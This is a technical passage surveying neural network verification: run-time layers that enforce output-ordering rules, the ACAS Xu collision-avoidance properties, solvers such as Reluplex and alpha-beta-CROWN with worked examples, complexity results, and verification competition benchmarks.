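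Run-time correction increased prediction time about twelvefold for the small network and sixfold for the ResNet-50, which implies that the networks alone took roughly 0.07 and 0.15 milliseconds per image. The added time would hardly matter in a system that makes one decision at a time, but a system that processes millions of images would need several times as much hardware.

The correction's usefulness is less clear. Suppose the network gives a maple tree a score of 10, a mushroom 9, and the next-best tree, an oak, only 4. The correction raises the oak's score to 9. Leino and colleagues motivate the rule with a program that averages scores over several pictures, but they did not test such a program. The program could get the same guarantee by ignoring every class outside the predicted groups, which would leave the oak's score at 4.

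### Rules with gaps

The layer enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. Leino and colleagues accept that it will follow a rule even when the rule forbids the correct class. Pal and Li measured how imperfect rules can affect accuracy. In their cell-classification task, enforcing the rules improved accuracy when training data were scarce. With more data, the unconstrained network became the most accurate, although it broke the rules far more often. They recommend their method where experts have validated the rules well.

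Missing rules are harder to notice. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. At 1,400 feet the danger is greater, but the property permits any advisory. Two aircraft at the speeds in the precondition close at about 1,940 feet per second, so they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds. If the system updates less often than that, the aircraft could pass through the band without the rule becoming active. This matters little in a solver benchmark, where any region will do as a test, but a run-time rule has to cover every situation in which it is needed.

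Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *CAffNet* that their constraint-enforcing layer guarantees only the specified constraints. It does not ensure that these constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate. They also recommend independent validation and monitoring.

### Preconditions that a program cannot check

Preconditions are easy to check for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but much harder to check for images. No simple formula over pixel values can check the precondition of a sensible rule such as "if there is a pedestrian in the picture, 'clear road' must not be the top class." A second network could detect pedestrians, but then the guarantee would hold only when that network is right.

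Leino and colleagues get round this for CIFAR-100 by using the network's own prediction as the precondition. The resulting rule can make an output consistent but not correct. If the network mistakes a truck for a maple tree, the correction keeps maple first and ranks the other four tree classes directly below it.

### Jumps at the edge of a rule

A ReLU network's logits change continuously with its input, but the corrected logits can jump where a rule starts to apply. Suppose the network ranks "clear of conflict" first in a head-on encounter at both 1,801 and 1,799 feet. The layer keeps that advisory at 1,801 feet but changes it to a turn at 1,799. An error of two feet in the measured distance can therefore change the advisory.

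Retraining could avoid the jump, because a retrained network might begin to favour the turn gradually, well before 1,800 feet. The layer cannot do this because it acts only where the rule is already active.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their layer can also produce sudden changes, here in a robot's commands. They report a proof that the robot still stays within the safe set. The proof relies on a model of how the robot moves, and safe-ordering constraints have no such model.

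### Scores that no longer mean what they did

Even if the logits' exact values mean little, as Leino and colleagues argue, they can decide the advisory once ACAS Xu averages them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the encounter is head-on. In that state the network outputs [900, 100, 300, 140, 500], which the layer changes to [100, 140, 500, 300, 900]. In the other state, which has a 90% chance, no rule applies. There, clear of conflict scores 600, strong right scores 540, and the other advisories score much less. The averages depend on how the layer corrects the first state:

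| Correction in the head-on state | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 536 |
| Rearranging the logits | 550 | 576 |
| Moving both scores to about 700 | 610 | 556 |

Rearranging the logits makes the aircraft turn, while under the smaller correction, which also satisfies the rule in the head-on state, it stays on course. The turn may well be the better choice here, but it came from reusing the score of 900, and neither the rule nor the network's training determined it.

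### Abstention in a real-time system

Leino and colleagues correct outputs instead of only flagging them because, they argue, a system such as ACAS Xu can't simply stop with an error message in flight. But their layer also returns no advisory when the active rules contradict each other. They reply that a meaningful set of rules should be satisfiable at every input. The rules in the ACAS Xu and Collision Detection tests never conflict, so the layer never has to abstain in those tests.

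For simple rules, engineers can check this before deployment. With two classes, they only need to compare the rules in pairs, and the 500 Collision Detection rules form only 124,750 pairs. Pairwise checks can miss conflicts when there are more than two classes, because three rules can form a cycle even if each pair is compatible.

Conflicts that occur only on a shared edge are easy to miss. In the earlier example, two rules contradict each other only at x = 0.5. Leino and colleagues treat abstaining at that point as acceptable. Changing one precondition from "at least 0.5" to "more than 0.5" would remove the conflict.

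### Adding a layer after training

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), which uses SMT solvers to find a safe network as similar as possible to the original, describes the self-correcting layer as a way to separate safety from training. Engineers can change the rules without modifying the network, but the network never learns to work with the corrections, which can cause problems when each output affects the next input.

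In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer a simulated drone through narrow mazes, with a layer that replaces unsafe accelerations with nearby safe ones. With an untrained network, the layer prevented every collision, but the drone never reached its goal. After training on 10,000 examples, the network without the layer reached the goal in 90 of 108 flights. Adding the layer after training reduced this to 60, while training with the layer in place raised it to 102.

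In one case the added layer stopped the drone before a bend. The sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept outputting the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. More training data removed the disadvantage. With the full data set, the drone reached its goal in 102 flights whether or not the layer was added, and in 96 when the network had been trained with it.

In 1,296 flights through further mazes, the network with the least training data hit a wall 18 times without the layer and never with it. But the guarantee assumes that the drone moves as the model predicts, so a gust of wind could push it out of its safe region even if every command was permitted.

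Zhao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated wheeled robot. When they added their layer after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. It arrived safely when they trained the network and layer together. Leino and colleagues tested individual outputs, not whole flights, so their results can't rule out such effects in ACAS Xu.

### Other layers, and the cost of "or"

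Many other layers enforce constraints on the values of a network's outputs. They can express margins and limits that orderings cannot, but most have trouble with rules that contain "or" because they require the set of safe outputs to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two safe outputs must also be safe. The rule "y0 < y1 or y0 < y2" violates this requirement. The outputs [2, 3, 0] and [2, 0, 3] both satisfy the rule, but their average, [2, 1.5, 1.5], does not.

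*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) combines an ordinary network with a second, very simple one whose outputs satisfy the constraints for every permitted input. At run time, a layer moves the first network's output towards the second's just far enough to satisfy the constraints, which takes only a few matrix operations and no search. For example, suppose the rule is y0 ≤ y1, the first network outputs [5, 3] and the second outputs [1, 4]. The first output violates the rule by 2 and the second satisfies it by a margin of 3, so the layer moves the output 2/5 of the way and returns [3.4, 3.4]. The method relies on the safe set being convex, as does the one in *Pinet* (2025), which projects outputs onto that set.

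Zhao and colleagues' layer handles any number of linear constraints joined by "and". For each small group of constraints, it finds a point where all of them hold exactly, and discards that point if it violates any other constraint. It then returns the remaining point closest to the network's output. With m constraints, there are up to 2^m − 1 groups. In a test with five outputs, the layer took about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs, compared with about 1.2 milliseconds for a network without it. A standard optimization solver took almost 26 seconds.

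Zhao and colleagues' robot also had to satisfy an "or" condition, since avoiding an obstacle means being outside at least one of its sides. They replaced this with a single smooth condition that is slightly stricter. For a four-sided obstacle, it can forbid positions up to about 14 centimetres from a side. The resulting limit on the robot's commands is linear because of the robot's equations of motion. Logits have no such equations, so this approach doesn't carry over directly to the head-on rule.

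In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle nonlinear constraints, including some with non-convex safe sets, such as staying outside an ellipse. Their layer repeatedly approximates the constraints with linear ones and takes a small step towards satisfying them. They prove that the violations shrink towards zero under certain smoothness conditions. In a test with 50 outputs and 80 constraints, violations of up to about 0.06 remained after 500 steps. A small violation may be harmless for a robot's position, but it still breaks an ordering, because the wrong class ranks higher even if y0 exceeds y1 by only 0.001. To enforce orderings this way, engineers would have to require a margin larger than the remaining error.

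Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, move most of the computation to training. Their network clips the values that enter its last layer to ranges computed by two simple models. A solver can then check a property using only those ranges and the last layer, and the training algorithm adjusts the last layer until the solver finds no counterexample. Training might not reach that point, but it did for every network they tested. They applied the method to linear inequalities and to pairs of labels that must not occur together. The second kind of property is a form of "or", since at least one label in each pair must be off. At run time, their classifiers were about twice as slow as an unconstrained network, while correcting each output exactly was up to 8,192 times slower.

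Konathala and colleagues handle "or" by controlling only which class comes first. Their layer can enforce any logical rule of this kind, including rules that link several classifications. It works out the consequences of the rules in advance and then settles the classifications in a fixed order. On a benchmark that involves finding paths across a 30 × 30 map, it always produced a valid path. The approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time, and the other exact methods ran out of time. Combined with a check of the preconditions, such a layer could enforce eight of the nine ACAS Xu orderings.

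| Layer | What it constrains | Handles "or"? | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | Order of the logits | Yes | 0.26 to 0.82 ms in the three tests |
| Pal and Li | Linear inequalities | Yes | About 29 ms with seven rules |
| Konathala and colleagues | Top class of each classification | Yes | A few parallel steps per classification |
| Constante Flores and colleagues | Linear constraints | No | A few matrix operations |
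| Zhao and colleagues | Linear inequalities | Only through a stricter substitute | About 1.3 ms with five outputs |
| Goertzen and colleagues | Smooth nonlinear constraints | In some cases | 500 steps in the test |
| Francobaldi and Lombardi | Linear inequalities, exclusive labels | For exclusive labels | About twice the network's own time |

The times come from different tasks and computers, so they give only a rough idea of the relative costs.

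The approaches could also be combined. The conjunction that FindSatConstraint returns contains no "or". With a small margin added, it becomes a set of linear constraints with a convex safe set. A layer like the one by Zhao and colleagues could then adjust the scores instead of rearranging them. In the head-on example, this would avoid giving strong right a score of 900, but it would take more computation per input.

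## Proving an ordering for every input in a region

The self-correcting layer acts on one output at a time, while region verification covers every input that meets the precondition. The head-on encounters in ACAS Xu property 3 alone include infinitely many inputs, so a solver can't test them one by one. It has to analyze the formula that the network computes.

### The search for a counterexample

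The solver's query describes a counterexample, so the property holds if the query is unsatisfiable. Besides the precondition and the negated postcondition, the query has to describe the network. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, use two variables for each hidden neuron: z, the weighted sum plus the bias, and h, the neuron's output. A linear equation defines z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and the ReLU becomes

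(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

If the solver finds values for all the variables that satisfy the query, the values of x are a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the answer is "unknown".

An ACAS Xu network adds 300 of these "or" conditions. Without them, the query for property 3 would be a set of linear inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly.

### One query or several

Negating a postcondition swaps "and" with "or", so the form of the rule determines how many queries the solver must run. Property 3 joins its literals with "or", so its negation is a single conjunction and one query is enough.

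Property 5 requires strong right (class 4) to be the top class, so an output violates it if any of its four literals fails. This gives four queries: y4 ≤ y0, y4 ≤ y1, y4 ≤ y2 and y4 ≤ y3. The solver must refute all four to prove the property, and any solution it finds is a counterexample. Local robustness with 100 classes likewise takes 99 queries.

An "or" in the precondition multiplies the number of queries. Property 6 covers intruders at an angle of at least 0.7 radians on either side, which makes two separate boxes of inputs. It requires clear of conflict to be the top class, which takes four queries per box, or eight in total.

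Restating a violation more simply can sometimes reduce the number of queries. Property 7 says that neither strong turn may be the top class. Negating the formula given earlier and multiplying out the brackets produces eight conjunctions. But a violation means that one of the strong turns scores at least as high as all three milder advisories, so two queries are enough, one for each strong turn.

### Why one literal may not cover a region

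At a single input, the search for a correction can pick one satisfiable conjunction and ignore the rest of the postcondition. The same shortcut can fail over a region. Suppose that a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and that its logits are

y0 = 0, y1 = x, y2 = 0.1 − x.

The postcondition is "y0 < y1 or y0 < y2". The literal y0 < y1 is true when x is above 0, and y0 < y2 is true when x is below 0.1. Every x satisfies at least one of these conditions, so the property holds everywhere. But y0 < y1 is false at x = −0.5, and y0 < y2 is false at x = 0.5, so a program that tried to prove just one of the literals for the whole region would fail.

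One remedy is to split the region at x = 0.05 and prove y0 < y2 on the left and y0 < y1 on the right. The split is unnecessary with the full query, which is whether any x satisfies both x ≤ 0 and 0.1 − x ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses such sums as certificates. A Farkas certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers, here 1 and 1, that combine a set of linear inequalities into a contradiction. A separate program can check the sum with exact arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the solver that found the multipliers.

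Another approach is to add a layer to the network that turns the whole requirement into one number, which is positive only if the property holds. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe this as a standard step. In the example, the number is the larger of y1 − y0 and y2 − y0. A ReLU can compute it, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), an identity that Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, also uses to build a maximum out of ReLUs. The new output is

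0.1 − x + ReLU(2x − 0.1),

and its smallest value is 0.05, at x = 0.05.

### Why solvers bound differences

Many solvers prove orderings by computing bounds on the logits. Bounding each logit separately can miss an ordering that always holds. Suppose that

y0 = 2h and y1 = 2h + 0.5,

where h is the output of a hidden neuron and lies between 0 and 1. Then y0 ranges from 0 to 2 and y1 from 0.5 to 2.5. The ranges overlap, and comparing the smallest y1 with the largest y0 gives a worst case of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. But that worst case combines h = 0 in one logit with h = 1 in the other. Both logits use the same h, so y1 is always exactly 0.5 higher.

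The solution is to subtract the logits first and then bound the difference. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the difference is also a weighted sum, whose weights are the differences between the two logits' weights. Here the difference is (2 − 2)h + 0.5 = 0.5, so the uncertainty about h disappears. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, first describe their method, CROWN, with separate bounds for each logit, and mention in a footnote that subtracting the weights gives a better result. In most networks the weights cancel only partly, but even partial cancellation can make the bound much tighter.

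### Reluplex

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a value, a lower bound and an upper bound, and links the variables with equations. It starts with all values at zero. When a variable is outside its bounds, simplex moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. If no other variable has room to move in the direction needed to bring it back, the inequalities contradict each other.

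Simplex can't handle ReLUs because they aren't linear. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. At first it lets them violate f = max(0, b), and then it repairs the violations one at a time.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two hidden neurons, f1 = ReLU(x) and f2 = ReLU(−x), whose output is f1 + f2. They search for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. If this output is y0 and a second logit y1 is always 0.5, any such input is a counterexample to y0 < y1. The table shows the values after each step.

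| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y0 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y0 is below 0.5 |
| Raise y0 and f1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 is not ReLU(b1) |
| Raise b1 and x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 is not −x |
| Lower b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The counterexample is x = 0.5, where the two logits tie. Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLU into separate active and inactive cases.

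Repairs can fail because fixing one ReLU can break another. When the program has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases. In one case, b is at least 0 and the ReLU is active, and in the other, b is at most 0 and the ReLU is inactive. The query is unsatisfiable only if every case leads to a contradiction. In the worst case, the program splits on all n ReLUs and solves 2^n linear problems. Simplex can solve each of these, so the search always ends.

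Two techniques keep the number of splits down. The first is to derive tighter bounds along the way. Suppose the query in the example had required an output of at least 1.5. Since x is between 0 and 1, b1 is too, so f1 is at most 1. b2 = −x is never positive, so f2 is 0. The output is therefore at most 1, which contradicts the query, and no split is necessary. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds determined the state of all the others.

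The other technique is conflict analysis, which SAT solvers also use. If the program has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that depends only on the first five, it can undo the last three at once without checking their remaining cases.

For property 3, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, far fewer than the 2^300 possible combinations of states. Reluplex also solved all eight simpler queries in a comparison with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three within about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none.

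### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

Bound propagation avoids case splits by replacing each ReLU with linear bounds. Suppose that a neuron's sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and h = z. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Such neurons are stable, and they need no approximation. The others are unstable, and the usual approximation consists of three inequalities:

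h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.5. This approximation, called a relaxation, is sound because it includes every true output, so if the relaxed network has no counterexample, the real network has none either.

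Here is a small network that shows how this works. The input x is between −1 and 1, and the three hidden neurons are

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), h3 = ReLU(x + 1).

The property is y0 < y1, and the difference between the logits is

y1 − y0 = 2h3 − h1 + 3h2 − 1.75.

Working through the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 shows that this difference equals 0.25 + |x|, so the property always holds. CROWN tries to prove it without cases:

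1. The neuron h3 is stable, because x + 1 is never negative. CROWN replaces it with x + 1.
2. The neuron h1 has a negative weight, so the difference is smallest when h1 is largest. CROWN replaces it with its upper line, (x + 1)/2.
3. The neuron h2 has a positive weight, so CROWN needs a lower line. Any line α(−x) with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

Substituting these into the formula gives

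y1 − y0 ≥ (1.5 − 3α)x − 0.25.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum is at one end of the interval and equals −0.25 − |1.5 − 3α|. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −1.75, and with α = 0.5 it is −0.25. The original CROWN always set α to 0 or 1 for unstable ReLUs, whichever gave the smaller gap between the line and the ReLU.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can safely stop at any time. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the bounds on the hidden neurons are held fixed, the best slopes give a bound equal to the minimum that a linear programming solver would find using the triangles.

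In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and makes these substitutions one layer at a time until only the input remains. It first needs bounds l and u for every neuron, which it computes in the same way. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows polynomially, roughly as m²n³.

The slopes also help with rules that contain "or". In the earlier example, the combined output was 0.1 − x + ReLU(2x − 0.1). Replacing the ReLU with α(2x − 0.1) gives a lower bound of −0.9 for α = 0 and −1 for α = 1, neither of which proves the property. But for α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.05, which proves the property without any splits. Using this slope is equivalent to averaging the two differences, y1 − y0 and y2 − y0. If their average is positive, at least one of them must be positive.

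### Branch and bound

A lower bound of −0.25 on y1 − y0 doesn't settle whether the property holds. The relaxed network reaches this bound at x = 0, but the real network gives 0.25 there, so this is a false alarm. Branch and bound deals with false alarms by splitting an unstable neuron into its two cases and computing new bounds for each.

Splitting on h1 is enough here. If x ≥ 0, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so the difference is 0.25 + x. If x ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so the difference is 0.25 − x. Both are at least 0.25, which proves the property. On a harder problem, the solver closes each branch it can prove, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits again.

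The split on h1 was easy to use because it simply halved the range of x. In a deep network, a split usually restricts a sum somewhere in the middle, and plain bound propagation can't take such a restriction into account. This is the problem that β-CROWN solves. Consider the branch x ≥ 0 again, and suppose that the program still uses the full range of x and the lower line with slope 0 for h2. Its bound is then x + 0.25, which falls to −0.75 at x = −1, a point outside the branch. Inside the branch, subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0 can only make the expression smaller, so

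y1 − y0 ≥ x + 0.25 − βx

is also valid. With β = 1 the bound becomes 0.25, and the branch is closed. The program adjusts one such multiplier for every split neuron, together with the slopes.

The program can also use the multipliers to detect impossible branches. Suppose one neuron's sum is x and another's is −x − 0.5. They can't both be active, because x would have to be at least 0 and at most −0.5. Plain bound propagation may miss this and keep returning a negative bound for the empty branch. With multipliers, the program subtracts βx for one neuron and β(−x − 0.5) for the other, which adds 0.5β in total. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the program can discard the branch.

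Before β-CROWN, many solvers used linear programming for every branch, which takes splits into account but is slow. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit per problem. A solver based on linear programming examined about 1,000 branches per problem and took 2,368 seconds on average. The β-CROWN solver examined about 208,000 branches and took 118 seconds, because a graphics processor can compute bounds for many branches at once.

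If the property is false, the order in which a solver explores the branches also affects how quickly it finds a counterexample. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) start with the branches that seem most likely to contain one, judging by how negative the bound is and how many splits the branch already has. This made verification up to 80 times faster on image classifiers. The method helps much less when the property is true, because the solver must then close every branch.

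The full tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 solver competition. Ladner and colleagues report that it now also adds linear constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can use mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1.

### What each method guarantees

All of these methods are sound in exact arithmetic, but only some are complete. (Rounding in the actual programs weakens both guarantees.)

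| Method | Complete? | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Yes | ReLU |
| Linear programming with triangles, no splits | No | ReLU |
| CROWN and α-CROWN, no splits | No | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, arctan and others |
| CROWN with splits but no test for impossible branches | No | ReLU |
| β-CROWN with splits | Yes | ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN with splits on smooth functions | Not in general | Tanh, sigmoid and others |

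Completeness depends on the activation function because a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split. Gokavarapu's completeness result applies only to piecewise-linear networks on bounded regions, and only if the solver is allowed to split every case.

Smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid never become exactly linear. CROWN can still bound them between two straight lines, for example a tangent and a line through two points of the curve, and the lines fit better as the range gets smaller. If one logit exceeds the other by at least some positive margin everywhere in a bounded region, dividing the region finely enough will prove it. But if the two logits are equal at a single point and their order never reverses, the solver may keep splitting forever.

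### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Proving even a single literal over a region is hard because the ReLUs act as "or" conditions. At a single input, the ordering problem is hard only when the rules contain "or" in certain combinations.

The proof by Katz and colleagues starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The negation of a is 1 − a, and the clause "a or b or c" becomes

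1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. The values for n clauses sum to n exactly when every clause is satisfied.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would make the construction fail. If every input is 0.5, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added a part to the network to exclude such values, but it accepts 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified flaws in the proof and repaired them.

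One way to exclude the intermediate values is to subtract a penalty for each input x:

0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

The penalty is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Let y0 be the sum of the clauses minus all the penalties, and let y1 be the constant n. The logit y0 can reach n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. So proving y0 < y1 for all inputs means proving that the formula has no solution. This network has only one hidden layer, which is consistent with Sälzer and Lange's more general result that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

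NP-completeness also requires that a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues suggested guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange object that the counterexample might need an enormous number of digits, which the original proof doesn't rule out. They instead guess the state of every ReLU, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This closes the gap in the proof, because a solvable linear program always has a solution with a reasonable number of digits.

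Finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows even for networks with only four neurons per layer. A counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but a proof may have to cover exponentially many cases. According to the same paper, even approximating the worst-case output of such networks to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard. A fast method such as CROWN therefore can't guarantee that its bounds are always close to the true values, unless P = NP.

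Other activation functions can make exact verification even harder. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for analytic functions, such as tanh and sigmoid, verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Considering only the finitely many numbers that a computer can represent does not help either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that verification is then PSPACE-complete if the rules can refer to a number's individual bits, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

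Sälzer and Lange also find that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and outputs the network has. Stable ReLUs are linear, so they don't count towards this limit once the solver has identified them. Most ReLUs are usually stable in a small region, so proving an ordering near one input of a large network can be easier than proving it for all the encounters a small ACAS Xu network might face.

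## How far region verification reaches and how far to trust it

In 2017, proving a property of one small ACAS Xu network could take days. By 2026, the best solvers settled each standard ACAS Xu problem in under two minutes and could prove some properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. They still fail on many smaller networks, and their results can be wrong if the code has bugs or mishandles rounding.

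### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 network-property pairs. It settled 166 of them in about ten days of running time, an average of nearly an hour and a half each.

| Property | Networks | Result | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | Holds | 2.7 hours |
| 1 | 4 | Timed out | – |
| 2 | 1 | Holds | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 35 | Violated | 39 minutes |
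| 3 | 42 | Holds | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 42 | Holds | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

Property 2 requires that the clear-of-conflict advisory not come last. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations of it acceptable, because the property applies only when the previous advisory was a turn, and the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Reluplex had answered correctly, but the property was stricter than necessary. The same property should account for 35 of the 36 networks that Leino and colleagues counted as unsafe when they tested their self-correcting layer.

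The annual solver competition, VNN-COMP, now uses 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all of them in 2026. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 problems include the five on which Reluplex timed out. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems in the results.

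Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement. All three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, but a fourth tool, nnenum, also proved all 139 true properties with 64 ordinary processor cores and no graphics processor. Better bounds alone are not enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes α-CROWN bounds and never splits a problem into cases, settled only 92 of the 186.

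The 2026 competition also included the 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu, which compare two runs of a network. Four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark from its designers, so it is unclear whether these violations would matter in flight.

### Results on harder networks

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2026, as it had the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That figure owes a lot to easy benchmarks. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN settled every one of those. Its results on some other benchmarks vary much more:

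| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Violated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
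| Certified training | Not reported | Images | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

Except for ACAS Xu, these benchmarks test local robustness, so each proof establishes many ordering literals at once. For example, a proof for CIFAR-100 shows that the predicted class outranks the other 99 throughout a small region around one image.

The percentages are success rates on selected images, not typical ones. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could already verify. For the vision transformers, images for which a standard attack found a counterexample were also left out.

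The certified-training benchmark was designed to be harder still. Its networks were trained with a method that makes robustness easier to prove. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the tool timed out on only 5% of them, but 18 of the benchmark's 60 problems come from that 5%. The tool had solved the other 42 within the limit, so settling 38 in the competition, with about six minutes per problem, is close to what one would expect.

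### Why size alone does not predict difficulty

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG-16 problems and only three-fifths of the transformer problems. Several factors besides parameter count affect how difficult a network is to verify.

The number of inputs matters because a solver can split the input region as well as ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes to check separately. Doing the same for 3,072 inputs would give 2^3072 boxes. This helps explain why solvers can handle some large networks with few inputs. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its problems.

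The size of the region can matter even more. Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around the same point at five distances, and Reluplex proved the property each time:

| Distance allowed in each input | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours |

A region ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long, since fewer ReLUs are stable in a wider region.

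When a solver proves an ordering for a large image network, the proof usually covers a far less interesting set of inputs than a proof for ACAS Xu does. An ACAS Xu proof can cover every head-on encounter within a range of distances and speeds. In the vision transformer benchmark, each colour value can change by at most 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a proof covers only images that look identical to a person.

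Training also changes the difficulty. The certified-training benchmark includes networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures to tolerate different changes:

| Network | Change tolerated | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
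| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The solver timed out less often on networks trained to tolerate larger changes, even though it had to cover wider regions. However, these networks' accuracy was more than 25 percentage points lower. Because of timeouts on the wide network trained at 2/255, its true rate of correct and robust predictions could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

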